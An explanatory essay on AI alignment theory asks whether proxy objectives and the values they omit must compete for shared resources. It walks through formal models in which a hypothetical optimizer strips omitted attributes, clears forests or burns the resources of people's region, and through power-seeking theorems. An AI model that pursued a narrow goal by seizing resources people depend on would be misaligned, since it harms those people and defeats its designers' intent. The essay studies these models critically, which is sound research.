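# Do Stated Goals and Omitted Values Have to Compete for the Same Resources?

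## The argument and the premise it depends on

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. An older worry in the field is that people value too many things to write them all down, so anyone who sets a goal for a powerful AI system gives it a partial list. According to a well-known argument, the system will then ruin whatever the list leaves out, even without malice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) repeats the common analogy of people who cut down a rainforest in pursuit of something else and harm the animals in it without meaning to.

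If the argument holds for every omission, a safe goal would have to mention everything that matters, which looks hopeless. If it holds only for some omissions, designers can concentrate on those and worry less about the rest. Which of these is true depends on a premise about resources that short versions of the argument tend to skip.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

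1. Designers can state only some of what they value.
2. A strong optimizer pushes the stated part as far as it can.
3. The stated and the unstated things draw on the same finite resources.
4. So the optimizer strips the unstated things of resources.

An optimizer here is anything that looks for ways to raise a score and acts on what it finds. An AI system, a company or a head teacher can be an optimizer.

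The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a much-quoted informal version of the argument in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a November 2014 comment on Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014) on the website Edge. Russell imagined a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

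Russell's remark about variables does not by itself explain why an optimizer would change the neglected ones. A system that maximizes a school's test scores has no reason to repaint the front door, because the door's colour does not affect the scores and the paint uses nothing that the scores need. The system has a reason to change a neglected variable only if something connects that variable to the objective. Russell's comment suggests one possible connection. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reproduces the two problems he listed just before the remark. The first is that the system's goal may not match human values, and the second is that any sufficiently capable system will want to preserve itself and to acquire "physical and computational resources" for its task. If the neglected good needs those same resources, the system has a reason to take them away from it.

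Russell's word "extreme" could mean extremely high or extremely low. The pressure on the neglected good is downward because that good uses up a resource the objective needs.

The story of Midas fits this reading well. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) opens with it and calls his wish an incomplete representation of what he wanted. Midas starved because his wish turned his food into gold, and the same matter could not be both. The wish's incompleteness would not have starved him on its own.

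### A school with thirty teaching hours

The remaining terms are easiest to learn from a simple example without AI. Suppose a school has 30 teaching hours a week for each class. It can spend them on tested subjects, such as reading and arithmetic, or on untested ones, such as music and history.

An *attribute* is one feature of the world that people care about, treated as a quantity that can go up or down. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth calls attributes "features" and gives one person's well-being and the amount of beauty in the world as examples. The school's two attributes that matter here are what pupils learn in the tested subjects and what they learn in the untested ones. For simplicity, this section assumes that each rises with the hours teachers spend on it.

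A *proxy objective* is the goal that designers give an optimizer in place of everything they want. Neth's everyday examples include test scores as a proxy for education and step counts as a proxy for health. Our school's governors want educated children, and they tell the head teacher to raise test scores. Untested learning is then an *omitted attribute*, something people value that is not part of the proxy objective.

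The 30 hours are a *shared budget*, a single finite resource that has to supply both attributes. They determine the *feasible set*, which is every combination of attributes that the available resources and technology allow. If *t* is the number of tested hours and *u* the number of untested hours, the feasible set is every pair with *t* + *u* ≤ 30 and neither number below zero. On a graph, it is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (30, 0) and (0, 30).

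If the school is inside the triangle, it might teach 16 tested hours and 10 untested ones, and lose the other four to a clumsy timetable. Those four hours are *slack*, unused or wasted resources that let one attribute rise without lowering any other. A head who fixes the timetable could move to 18 and 12, increasing both. A head who cares only about scores would move to 20 and 10. Although this head is optimizing for a goal that omits music, the change does not yet harm music, which keeps its hours.

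The school has then reached the *Pareto frontier*, the set of combinations at which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Here it is the sloping edge of the triangle, where *t* + *u* = 30. The limit on hours is now a *binding constraint*, so every further hour of arithmetic has to come out of music or history. A head judged only on test scores will keep making that trade, moving to 25 and 5 and finally to 30 and 0. The trading stops there because zero is the *lower bound*, the worst level an attribute can reach. If the law required three hours of music a week, the head would stop at 27 and 3.

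A point on the Pareto frontier can be a bad outcome, even though economists call such points efficient. A school that has abolished music is on the frontier just as much as one that divides its week evenly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant whose AI manager has a fixed budget for ingredients and cares about two attributes, meals served and customer satisfaction. One point on the restaurant's frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction. The manager could end up there even though its goal includes both attributes, if it weighs them differently from the owners. So including every value in the goal doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, though the argument here is about values that are left out.

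A *rival good* is one that leaves less for others when someone uses it. A teacher's hour is rival, because an hour spent on fractions cannot also be spent on the choir. A song is not rival, since any number of classes can sing it. Goals can compete only over something rival, but that condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because even a song takes time to teach and to sing.

Calling the school at 30 and 0 a disaster requires a further judgment. A parent might think that 30 hours of excellent reading and arithmetic are better than the old mix of 16 and 10. Neth has one premise that maximizing the proxy drives the omitted attributes to their minimum and a separate premise that such a minimum is bad. How bad it is depends on how much the lost attribute mattered and how low its lower bound is. Losing all breathable air, for example, would be much worse than losing all music lessons.

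### Why the resource premise is a claim about the world

We call step 3 the shared-budget premise. It concerns the resources that go into the things people value, such as hours, land and energy, and the technology that turns those resources into those things. The claim that designers can state only part of what they value is instead about people and the limits of what they can put into words. The claim that a strong optimizer pushes the stated part as far as it can is about machines, or whoever does the optimizing.

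Music and test scores compete because the school's hours are limited, whoever runs it. If a computer program replaced the head teacher, the week would still have 30 hours, however capable the program was. Now suppose the head returns with the same order to raise test scores, and a former pupil leaves money that the school may spend only on extra music teachers, who work after the ordinary day ends. Cutting music would then free no hours for arithmetic, so a head who cared only about scores would have no reason to cut it. This change to the school removes the harm, even though the optimizer is the same and its goal still omits music.

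The formal literature treats the premise in the same way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who formalized the argument, write that a "physical constraint" on which states of the world can exist "forces an agent to make tradeoffs". They assume this constraint in proving that optimizing an incomplete objective for long enough can leave people arbitrarily worse off. Cross and colleagues likewise note that their result depends heavily on the shape of the feasible set. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could destroy civilization, says that not every proxy becomes harmful under optimization, and that the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

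Nobody can therefore settle the shared-budget premise by studying AI systems alone. The premise may also hold for some pairs of attributes and not others. Arithmetic and music may compete for the same teachers while arithmetic and the school garden do not. This can change over time, since two attributes may stop competing after an invention or start competing when a population doubles. When someone asserts that omitted values "will" lose their resources, it is fair to ask which values and which resources they mean.

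### Four positions

Views on the premise fall roughly into four camps. A useful way to compare them is by what each camp thinks the optimizer would gain from taking the resources that an omitted attribute still uses.

The first position is that stated goals and omitted values compete by default. Nearly everything people value needs matter, energy, space or time, and a strong optimizer can use more of all of these, so giving resources to one almost always leaves less for the other. This position relies on *instrumental resource acquisition*, the general tendency to gather matter, energy, money or computing power because they help with almost any goal. In the school example, this is the shift from 20 and 10 to 30 and 0.

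Some reply that growth enlarges the total, so the stated and omitted attributes can rise together. Growth makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the school finds another 10 hours a week, it can teach 30 tested hours, nearly double the original 16, and still keep its 10 hours of music and history. But a head who cares only about scores would rather teach 40 tested hours and no music or history, which the longer week also allows.

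Others hold that many goods draw on separate budgets, so that more of one takes nothing from another, as with the money for evening music. In such cases the optimizer can leave the omitted attribute alone without giving up any of its stated goal, so its indifference to the attribute does no damage. This holds only if the budgets stay separate once somebody has a strong motive to merge them. A determined head teacher might ask the evening music teachers to drill spelling instead, or go to court to break the terms of the gift.

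The last position is that total resources are, or will become, so large that sparing the omitted goods would take only a tiny share of them. Suppose a school had 10,000 teaching hours a week. Ten hours of music would take a thousandth of them, but a head who wanted only the highest possible score would still care about losing that thousandth. The position therefore depends on a further assumption about the optimizer. It might care a little about music, or it might have a *satiable goal*, one that limited resources can meet fully or nearly so. An example is getting every pupil past the exam, since the optimizer has no use for the remaining hours once every pupil has passed.

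Someone could hold several of these positions at once. They might think that growth will provide enough material goods, that friendship never competed much with those goods, and that competition for land will be a problem.

### Where they part

Much of the disagreement depends on *optimization strength*, which is how close an optimizer can bring the world to the best possible score on its objective. A weak optimizer may never use up the slack. A head who tidies the timetable and then runs out of ideas helps the tested subjects and leaves music unchanged, so anyone who looked only at that year's results would conclude that the two do not compete. A stronger head reaches the frontier, where further gains for the tested subjects take resources from music. So if stated and omitted goods don't conflict at one level of strength, that is only weak evidence that they won't at the next level up.

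The optimizer's strength also matters to the reply that the total can grow, because an optimizer that can enlarge the total can usually find uses for what it adds. Growth leaves more for omitted values only if the total grows faster than the optimizer's use of it. If the school gains two hours every year and the tested subjects take one of them, music can gain time as well. But if the tested subjects take three, music loses time even though the school has more hours, and the rising total will make the loss harder to notice.

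Some resources cannot grow. A school can hire teachers and put up buildings, but a child's day has 24 hours however rich the school becomes. Growth elsewhere doesn't directly relieve the shortage of a fixed resource, and may worsen it by adding more uses that compete for it. Human attention and time are the obvious candidates. Trust is harder to classify, since people can both build it and use it up.

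The most important question is whether harm requires competition at all. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund et al., 2026) derives catastrophic outcomes from how little a proxy objective conveys about what its designers want, without assuming a shared budget. In the school example, suppose the quickest way to raise reading scores is a kind of drill that makes children hate books. The drill takes no time from other subjects, and it would do the same damage if the school had 10,000 hours a week. If much of the danger is of this kind, the omitted values could still be ruined even if all three replies to the argument are correct about resources.

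## What the formal model assumes and what it proves

Marklund and colleagues derive catastrophe without assuming a shared budget, but the proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relies on one at an identifiable step. Their model is simple enough to set out in full, and a few small changes to it show which facts about the world their conclusion depends on.

### The model

In this model, a state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. A utility function *U* turns the list into a single number that measures how good the state is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume *U* is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the state makes only a tiny change in utility. They also assume *U* is strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any one attribute is always an improvement if the others stay the same.

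The model has a cost function *C*, and a state *s* is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. The cost function is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising any attribute raises *C*. Each attribute has a lower bound. For the school with 30 teaching hours, *C* would be *t* + *u* − 30, and both lower bounds would be zero.

The people in the model cannot change the world themselves, so they rely on an AI system, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a robot. They give it a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute it includes. The robot gains nothing directly by raising or lowering the omitted attributes.

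The robot then moves the world smoothly from its starting state through other feasible states, and in the end it brings the proxy score as high as the feasible set allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot works, so their results hold for any method of optimization. But the results concern only the end of the process. As Neth points out, they don't establish how long this takes, and people may be better off for a while along the way.

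### The exchange step

According to Theorem 1, if the world settles at some final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof uses the same idea as the school example. As long as any music is left, a head who cares only about test scores can raise them by moving an hour from music to arithmetic.

The general proof runs the same way:

1. Suppose the robot settles at a state where some omitted attribute is still above its lower bound.
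2. Lower that attribute by a small amount. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy does not depend on it.
3. The cost of the state falls below zero, because *C* is strictly increasing in every attribute.
4. Since *C* is continuous, the robot can now raise one of the stated attributes slightly and still have a feasible state.
5. The proxy score goes up, so the robot had not reached the highest feasible score after all.

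The shared-budget premise is that the robot can lower an omitted attribute and use what this frees to raise a stated one. This is possible only if the omitted attribute was using something that the stated attribute can use. In the model this is true of every attribute, because *C* turns the whole state into one number with one limit. Lowering any attribute reduces that number, which leaves room to raise any other.

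The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, describes this budget as a fixed, finite resource that readers could think of as money. It argues informally that improvements "usually" require resources and that getting more resources "often" requires sacrifices, while the model allows no exceptions. The supplement to an earlier draft of the paper, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), says that a physical constraint "may prevent" all attributes from rising together forever, which is weaker than the mathematics. The next sentence says that the feasible set "enforces tradeoffs", which does match the mathematics.

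Rohin Shah, who writes the newsletter, connects Theorem 1 to older work on instrumental resource acquisition, since the AI system will extract whatever resources an omitted attribute was using and apply them elsewhere. By taking *C* to be strictly increasing, the model assumes rather than proves that the resources behind each omitted attribute are useful for the stated goal.

An anonymous reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published it, wrote that the strict-increase assumptions "are doing a lot of work" and worried that a hasty reader would think the paper proved more than it does. In the reviewer's paraphrase of Theorem 1, if moving in one direction always makes room for gains in other directions, an optimal agent will move that way as far as it can. Put like that, the theorem is close to obvious. The reviewer couldn't decide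 whether this was a fault, since it is useful to turn an intuition into a theorem, and later raised the paper's score when the two researchers promised a clearer presentation. The conference's overall assessment was likewise positive about formalizing "accepted lore", despite doubts about how well the paper applies to real systems.

The proof is correct, and I think it is mainly useful for directing criticism to its assumptions. Anyone who thinks an omitted attribute will keep its resources has to say which assumption is false in that case.

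### How bad the final state can be

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that a state with every omitted attribute at its lower bound may not be a bad one. Their Theorem 2 gives two conditions, compactness and a low lower bound, under which it can be arbitrarily bad.

For any level of utility, the states that are at least that good and satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 must form a compact set, ignoring the lower bounds for now. Compact here means that the set includes its own boundary and does not extend infinitely in any direction. Roughly, anyone who keeps pushing the world in one direction will eventually reach a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

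The school fails this test if a tested hour and an untested hour are always worth the same, because swapping one for the other never changes the total. If we ignore the lower bounds, the swapping could go on forever, to 40 and −10 hours, then to 1,030 and −1,000. Negative hours are impossible, but the calculation shows that if every trade is even, a head can make all of them without doing harm overall.

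Compactness requires trades to get worse as they continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with the *sensitivity* of an attribute, roughly the utility people gain from spending one more unit of the budget on it. They prove that the set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, utility and cost are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, and the cost of an extra unit never drops below some fixed minimum. Falling sensitivity is common in ordinary life. For example, the twentieth hour of arithmetic in a week probably helps a child much less than the first.

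The other condition is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If compactness holds, then for any chosen level of utility, however low, each omitted attribute has a threshold. If the attribute's lower bound is below that threshold, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to the chosen level or lower. Compactness is also necessary for this guarantee. Without it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy that a robot could maximize while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

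The proof that compactness is sufficient uses the exchange step again. Among the feasible states that meet the chosen level of utility, one has the highest proxy score, because a continuous function has a maximum on a compact set. If the lower bound leaves room, the robot can start from that state, lower an omitted attribute a little further, and use the freed resources to raise a stated one. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any state that meets the chosen level, so a robot that maximizes the proxy will end up below that level.

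So the famous conclusion that an incomplete objective leaves people arbitrarily worse off applies to worlds where something they value can fall arbitrarily far.

### A recommender with one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content on a website. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. This limit represents users' finite attention and the space on the screen. Ad revenue is easy to measure, community well-being is extremely hard, and the other two are in between. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

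The example needs lower bounds of zero. Below zero, the square of an attribute grows as the attribute decreases, so the cost function would no longer be strictly increasing.

Suppose the website starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with the attributes in the order just given, and the robot maximizes the sum of the first two. These are some of the states it could pass through:

| State | Total of the squares | Proxy score | Utility |
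|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 6, 6), the start | 90 | 6 | 18 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5), the best feasible state | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), the end | 100 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the robot helps, because the start has a little slack and diversity and well-being are so high that moving some of their budget to revenue and engagement quality is a good trade. After (5, 5, 5, 5) the trades turn bad. Between (7, 7, 1, 1) and the end, the robot gives up one unit each of diversity and well-being for 0.07 more revenue and 0.07 more engagement quality. No designer who saw that trade would approve it. The robot makes it because the proxy score rises from 14 to 14.14 and its objective doesn't include diversity or well-being.

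In the published plot of the example, utility also rises, levels off and then drops below its starting value, whichever two attributes the designers put in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend that people keep revising the objective while the system runs. In this case, that could mean stopping at (5, 5, 5, 5).

They also say that utility falls in this example because it meets the conditions of Theorem 2, which is not quite right. With squares as the cost, a diversity of −1 would use as much of the budget as a diversity of 1, so the robot gains nothing by going below zero, even if it can. Utility stops at 14.14, which is disappointing for the website but far from arbitrarily bad. Whether utility falls at all depends on where the website began. From (3, 3, 3, 3), where utility is only 12, the same final state would be an improvement.

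### The same recommender with two budgets

Now suppose that the squares of revenue and engagement quality can add up to at most 50, and the squares of diversity and well-being have a separate budget of 50. This could happen if volunteers run the community side of the website on pages without ads, and their time can't be used for anything else. The best feasible state is still (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20.

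Suppose the website starts at (3, 3, 5, 5), where utility is 16, and the robot has the same proxy as before. The robot raises revenue and engagement quality to their maximum of 5 each. If it leaves diversity and well-being at 5, utility rises to 20. The robot has then maximized an incomplete objective and produced the best state the world allows, without any loss along the way.

The exchange step no longer works, because cutting diversity frees part of a budget that cannot be used for revenue. Having two separate limits breaks the model's assumption that *C* is strictly increasing. Once revenue and engagement quality have used up their own budget of 50, cutting diversity makes no room for more of either.

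No cost function can combine the two limits and still satisfy the assumption. Suppose one did, and was continuous and strictly increasing in all four attributes. The state (5, 5, 5, 5) is feasible, so its cost is at most zero. The state (5, 5, 0, 0) must then cost strictly less than zero, so revenue could rise slightly above 5 with the other attributes unchanged. But that would exceed the first budget. By assuming a strictly increasing *C*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude any world where stated and omitted attributes have separate budgets, so their theorem is not evidence that such worlds are rare.

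Separate budgets remove the robot's reason to harm diversity and well-being but don't give it a reason to protect them. The robot is indifferent between (5, 5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 0, 0) because they have the same proxy score, even though the first is worth 20 and the second 10. The second is also worse than the 14.14 the robot reached with a single budget. A robot that leaves alone whatever it has no reason to change would stay at (5, 5, 5, 5), but that is a further assumption.

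The separation also has to be complete. Suppose diversity and well-being each use a little of the first budget, with each using one hundredth of its squared value. If both stay at 5, revenue and engagement quality can reach only about 4.975 each. The robot would then cut diversity and well-being to zero to gain 0.05 on its proxy score, and utility would fall from 19.95 to 10. A robot that maximizes the proxy would make this cut for any overlap, however small, although a smaller overlap would reduce its gain.

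### Neth's objections

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is a poor explanation of why the theorem's outcome is bad. The condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

It is too weak because it can hold when maximizing the proxy makes things better. In Neth's example, people care about happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). Utility is *x* + *y*, the lower bounds are zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each. A robot that maximizes only happiness drives beauty to zero, which leaves both happiness and utility at about 4.25.

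The robot has done harm if the world started at (3, 3), worth 6, but has left people slightly better off if it started at (2, 2), worth 4. Compactness holds in both cases. In the second, the lower bound prevents a net loss because beauty had only two units to lose.

Changing that lower bound shows how Theorem 2 works. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would reduce it to −10, and utility would end at about −5.7. If beauty could fall to −100, utility would end at about −95.7. Happiness never rises above 4.33 however far beauty falls, so each further loss of beauty adds almost no happiness. The robot and its objective are the same in both cases, and the loss of utility depends only on how low beauty can go.

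The compactness assumption is too strong because it rules out any utility function that is bounded below. Suppose utility can never go below zero. Then the set of feasible states with utility of at least zero is the set of all feasible states. If we ignore the lower bounds on states, this set extends downward without limit, so it isn't compact. Yet it seems reasonable to think that there is a limit to how bad things can be, and proxies can surely still do harm if there is.

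Neth makes the point by running *x* + *y* through an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The new utility function ranks every state as the old one did, and the robot still ends in the same corner. But compactness now fails, even though neither the world nor people's preferences have changed.

Neth offers two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest possible utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound.
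- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than today's.

If Minimal Balance holds, Theorem 1 implies that maximizing the proxy misses the best feasible state. If the stronger condition, Actual Balance, holds, the theorem implies that people end up worse off than they started. In the example with happiness and beauty, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). Actual Balance also holds for the one-budget recommender at (3, 3, 6, 6), where the best possible result without any diversity is about 17.3, below the website's current 18.

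Actual Balance rests on the idea that the present world is already fairly well-rounded. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department might gain something by publishing more papers that are each a little less significant, but no number of papers with no significance would make its research better than it is now. This assumption is more believable than compactness. It is also less demanding, because it only requires people to say which states are better than others, without measuring by how much.

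Both conditions still rely on Theorem 1, however, as the two-budget recommender shows. Minimal Balance holds because both omitted attributes are well above zero in its best state, (5, 5, 5, 5). If the website starts at (4, 4, 5, 5), worth 18, Actual Balance holds too, because the best feasible state without diversity is worth only about 17.1. Yet the robot can maximize its proxy and raise that value to 20. Neth has given a better account of why a world stripped of its omitted attributes would be bad, but the claim that the robot would strip them still comes entirely from the exchange step.

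Neth also measures the loss in two ways, by comparing the robot's final state with the best feasible state and with the starting state. In the one-budget recommender, the first loss is 5.86 and the second is 3.86. The first is also the most utility worth giving up to learn the full utility function and maximize that instead. When both losses are small, an incomplete objective may be a sensible choice.

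### What remains to be shown about the world

Nobody has written down the real cost function. The remedies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell depend on knowing how attributes trade off, and another NeurIPS reviewer wrote that such knowledge "seems difficult to obtain in a complex environment". The missing cost function is an even bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the theorem as a prediction. Cross and colleagues avoid the cost function by allowing a feasible set of almost any shape, including for proxies that mention every attribute, but someone still has to specify that shape. Marklund and colleagues, who share the concern about catastrophe, write that it remains unclear whether scenarios like the one in this model are easy to avoid.

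Before applying the theorem to an attribute people value, one must show that it shares a binding constraint with at least one stated goal. One shared budget is enough, even if the attribute also draws on others that the robot cannot use. In the recommender, the robot might remove diversity because it takes up screen space, but have no reason to change well-being because volunteers supply it.

How far the attribute can fall and how much of it people have now also matter. Law and custom partly determine both, though a legal minimum helps only if the optimizer cannot get around it.

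The model also keeps the cost function fixed throughout the process, so no discovery, such as a new source of energy or a better teaching method, can make more states feasible. The theorem therefore does not cover the argument that growth will protect omitted values.

The model also assumes that the proxy is strictly increasing, which rules out satiable goals. If the designers had asked only for revenue and engagement quality of at least 5 each, the robot could stop at (5, 5, 5, 5) even with a single budget. It could still trade the omitted attributes for more revenue and engagement quality, but doing so would no longer raise its score. Whether powerful AI systems will have satiable goals depends on how people build them.

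Evidence that the budget is shared has to come from physics, economics and ecology. It is far from obvious that friendship competes with steel production, or a coral reef with a cure for cancer. People who assume competition by default respond that such pairs only look separate.

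## The case that competition is the default

A cure for cancer and a coral reef compete for resources, even though they seem to need quite different things, because the matter in the reef is useful for finding the cure. A strong optimizer looking for the cure would want more experiments, and those take laboratories, computers and electricity. Laboratories need concrete, and builders can make cement from the reef's limestone.

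The case for competition by default generalizes from chains like this one. Matter, energy, space and computing power help with almost any goal, and an optimizer can often convert one into another. Two attributes can therefore share a budget even if they have no ingredient in common. In the two-budget recommender, cutting diversity freed volunteers' time, which could not be converted into ad revenue. People who expect competition by default think a strong enough optimizer would usually find a way to convert it.

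### From basic drives to convergent goals

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be there by default, unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. This left open the possibility that careful design could prevent these tendencies.

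Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means to another goal. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so even a brilliant agent might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

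Even a goal that seems to need almost no materials can create demand for them. An AI system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them with more computers. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* notes that a system can also use time, space, matter and energy for backups and protection, which help it keep working on whatever its goal is.

A goal that can be fully met does not always avoid the problem. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a system trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. If such a system can't predict how much computing power the proof will take, it may try to acquire a great deal until it finds the proof.

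These arguments explain why a resource would be useful. They don't say when it would be worth the trouble of getting.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model to answer that question. It works like this:

1. The universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state.
2. The agent has a pool of resources. At each time step, it can send some of them to each region and choose an action there.
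3. The resources in a region determine which actions the agent can take. An action may change the region, use up resources or produce new ones.
4. Whatever an action leaves or produces goes back into the pool, and the agent can use it in any region at the next step.
5. At the end, the agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. It follows whichever plan gives the highest total.

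Resources here include machines and techniques, because having them makes new actions possible. A spacecraft, for example, lets the agent reach regions it could not reach before.

The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. The model uses indifference to represent omitted attributes. If a region contains everything people value about a forest and the agent's goal omits all of it, the agent's only reason to act there is to gain resources for use elsewhere.

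The regions affect each other only through the agent's pool, which acts as a shared budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed that lowering any attribute makes room to raise any other. In this model, that trade-off requires the agent to be able to extract something from one region and use it in another. People could investigate whether this is possible for a real forest or reef.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a *cheap lunch* if every action in it gives back at least the resources it used and some action also produces new ones. Their example is making solar panels, which uses energy that the panels eventually replace. The formal definition is slightly stricter, since each action has to return its resources by the next time step.

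They prove three theorems:

- **Theorem 1:** Suppose one of the agent's best plans leaves idle whatever a cheap lunch would need. If the agent is indifferent to the region, at least one of its best plans extracts resources there. This shows only that extraction wouldn't lower the score.
- **Theorem 2:** Suppose the new resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then all of its best plans extract something from the region.
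- **Theorem 3:** The same is true of an agent that cares about the region, if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose by changing the region's state.

Even Theorem 2 guarantees only one action that produces new resources. That action might be cutting down the whole forest or putting a solar panel in a clearing. How much the agent takes depends on what is available, how hard it is to extract and how much more the agent can use.

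### When extraction pays

Suppose an AI system runs a factory, and its goal is to make as many products as possible. Each product takes one unit of energy, and the system starts with 10 units. A forest and a marsh are nearby, and the system places no value on either. Clearing the forest uses 3 units and provides 8 units of fuel. Draining the marsh for its peat uses 6 units and provides only 4.

| Plan | Calculation | Products |
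|---|---|---|
| Leave both alone | 10 | 10 |
| Clear the forest | 10 − 3 + 8 | 15 |
| Drain the marsh | 10 − 6 + 4 | 8 |
| Do both | 10 − 3 + 8 − 6 + 4 | 13 |

The system clears the forest and leaves the marsh alone, although it gives equally little weight to both. The marsh survives only because draining it would use more units than it yields. If a better pump cut the units needed from 6 to 3, draining would bring a net gain of 1 unit, and the system would clear the forest, drain the marsh and make 16 products. A more capable system is more likely to invent that pump, so being hard to extract protects a resource less as optimizers get stronger.

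Caring a little about the forest may not save it either. If the system valued a standing forest as much as 2 products, it would still clear the forest to gain 5 more. It would keep the forest if it valued it as much as 6 products.

Now suppose the system can also get 1,000 units, after costs, from solar panels in a desert. It can make 1,010 products if it spares the forest and 1,015 if it doesn't, so it still clears the forest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this point in reply to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave people alone. They say this would follow only if agents also gained nothing, after costs, by stripping the place where people live, which they find implausible given how much sunlight and biomass the Earth has.

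Better opportunities elsewhere can protect the forest only when the system can't pursue both at once. Say it has a single machine, which can gain 5 units from a day in the forest or 20 from a day in the desert. A day in the forest then leaves the system with 15 fewer units than a day in the desert. This is why the theorems require a cheap lunch to use only resources that would otherwise be idle. The protection ends when the desert is full of panels, or when the system can easily build a second machine and has no better use for it.

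### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example, the Bit Universe, in which extracting resources takes no energy. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can gain one unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns that bit into an X. It can also use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, though some regions may count for more than others.

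Suppose there are two regions of four bits. People live in the first, which reads 1010, and the agent is indifferent to it. The second reads 0000, and the agent scores one point for every 1 in it. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two bits of its own region to turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns all four of the people's bits instead, it can turn its whole region into 1111 and score 4, so it leaves the people's region as XXXX, with every bit burned.

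The agent strips the region completely because it can use every unit of energy. If its own region had started at 1110, it would have needed to burn only one of the people's bits, and burning the other three would have made no difference to it. In general, Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent burns all or all but one of the bits in a region it doesn't care about, as long as the other regions have at least as many 0s as that region has bits.

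They then let the agent care about the people's region, but not about what the people value there, and the people still don't get what they want. If each 1 in that region counts for ten points, the agent burns bits from the other region to turn 1010 into 1111. If the people valued the pattern 1010, they have lost it, even though the agent sent resources into their region.

### From one goal to most goals

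The regions model starts with an agent that has a particular goal, whereas Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), proved theorems about most goals. In their model, as Thorstad explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A state gives the agent more power the better it can expect to do from there across the different rewards it might have. Turner and colleagues shuffle the rewards among the states and count how often each choice comes out best. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle in one of two places, and these three end points have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The highest reward is in the room in four of the six possible orders, so most orders favour entering it. The theorems are thus mainly about keeping options open.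 Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that the best policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a more general result that doesn't rely on regions or rewards at each step. He imagines an agent with randomly chosen preferences about final outcomes, and defines its power as the range of probabilities it can give to those outcomes. If one option lets the agent do everything a second option would and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first option widens the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Having more money, energy or computing power comes close to widening the range this way, though Tarsney says it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to treat a resource as useful for any end.

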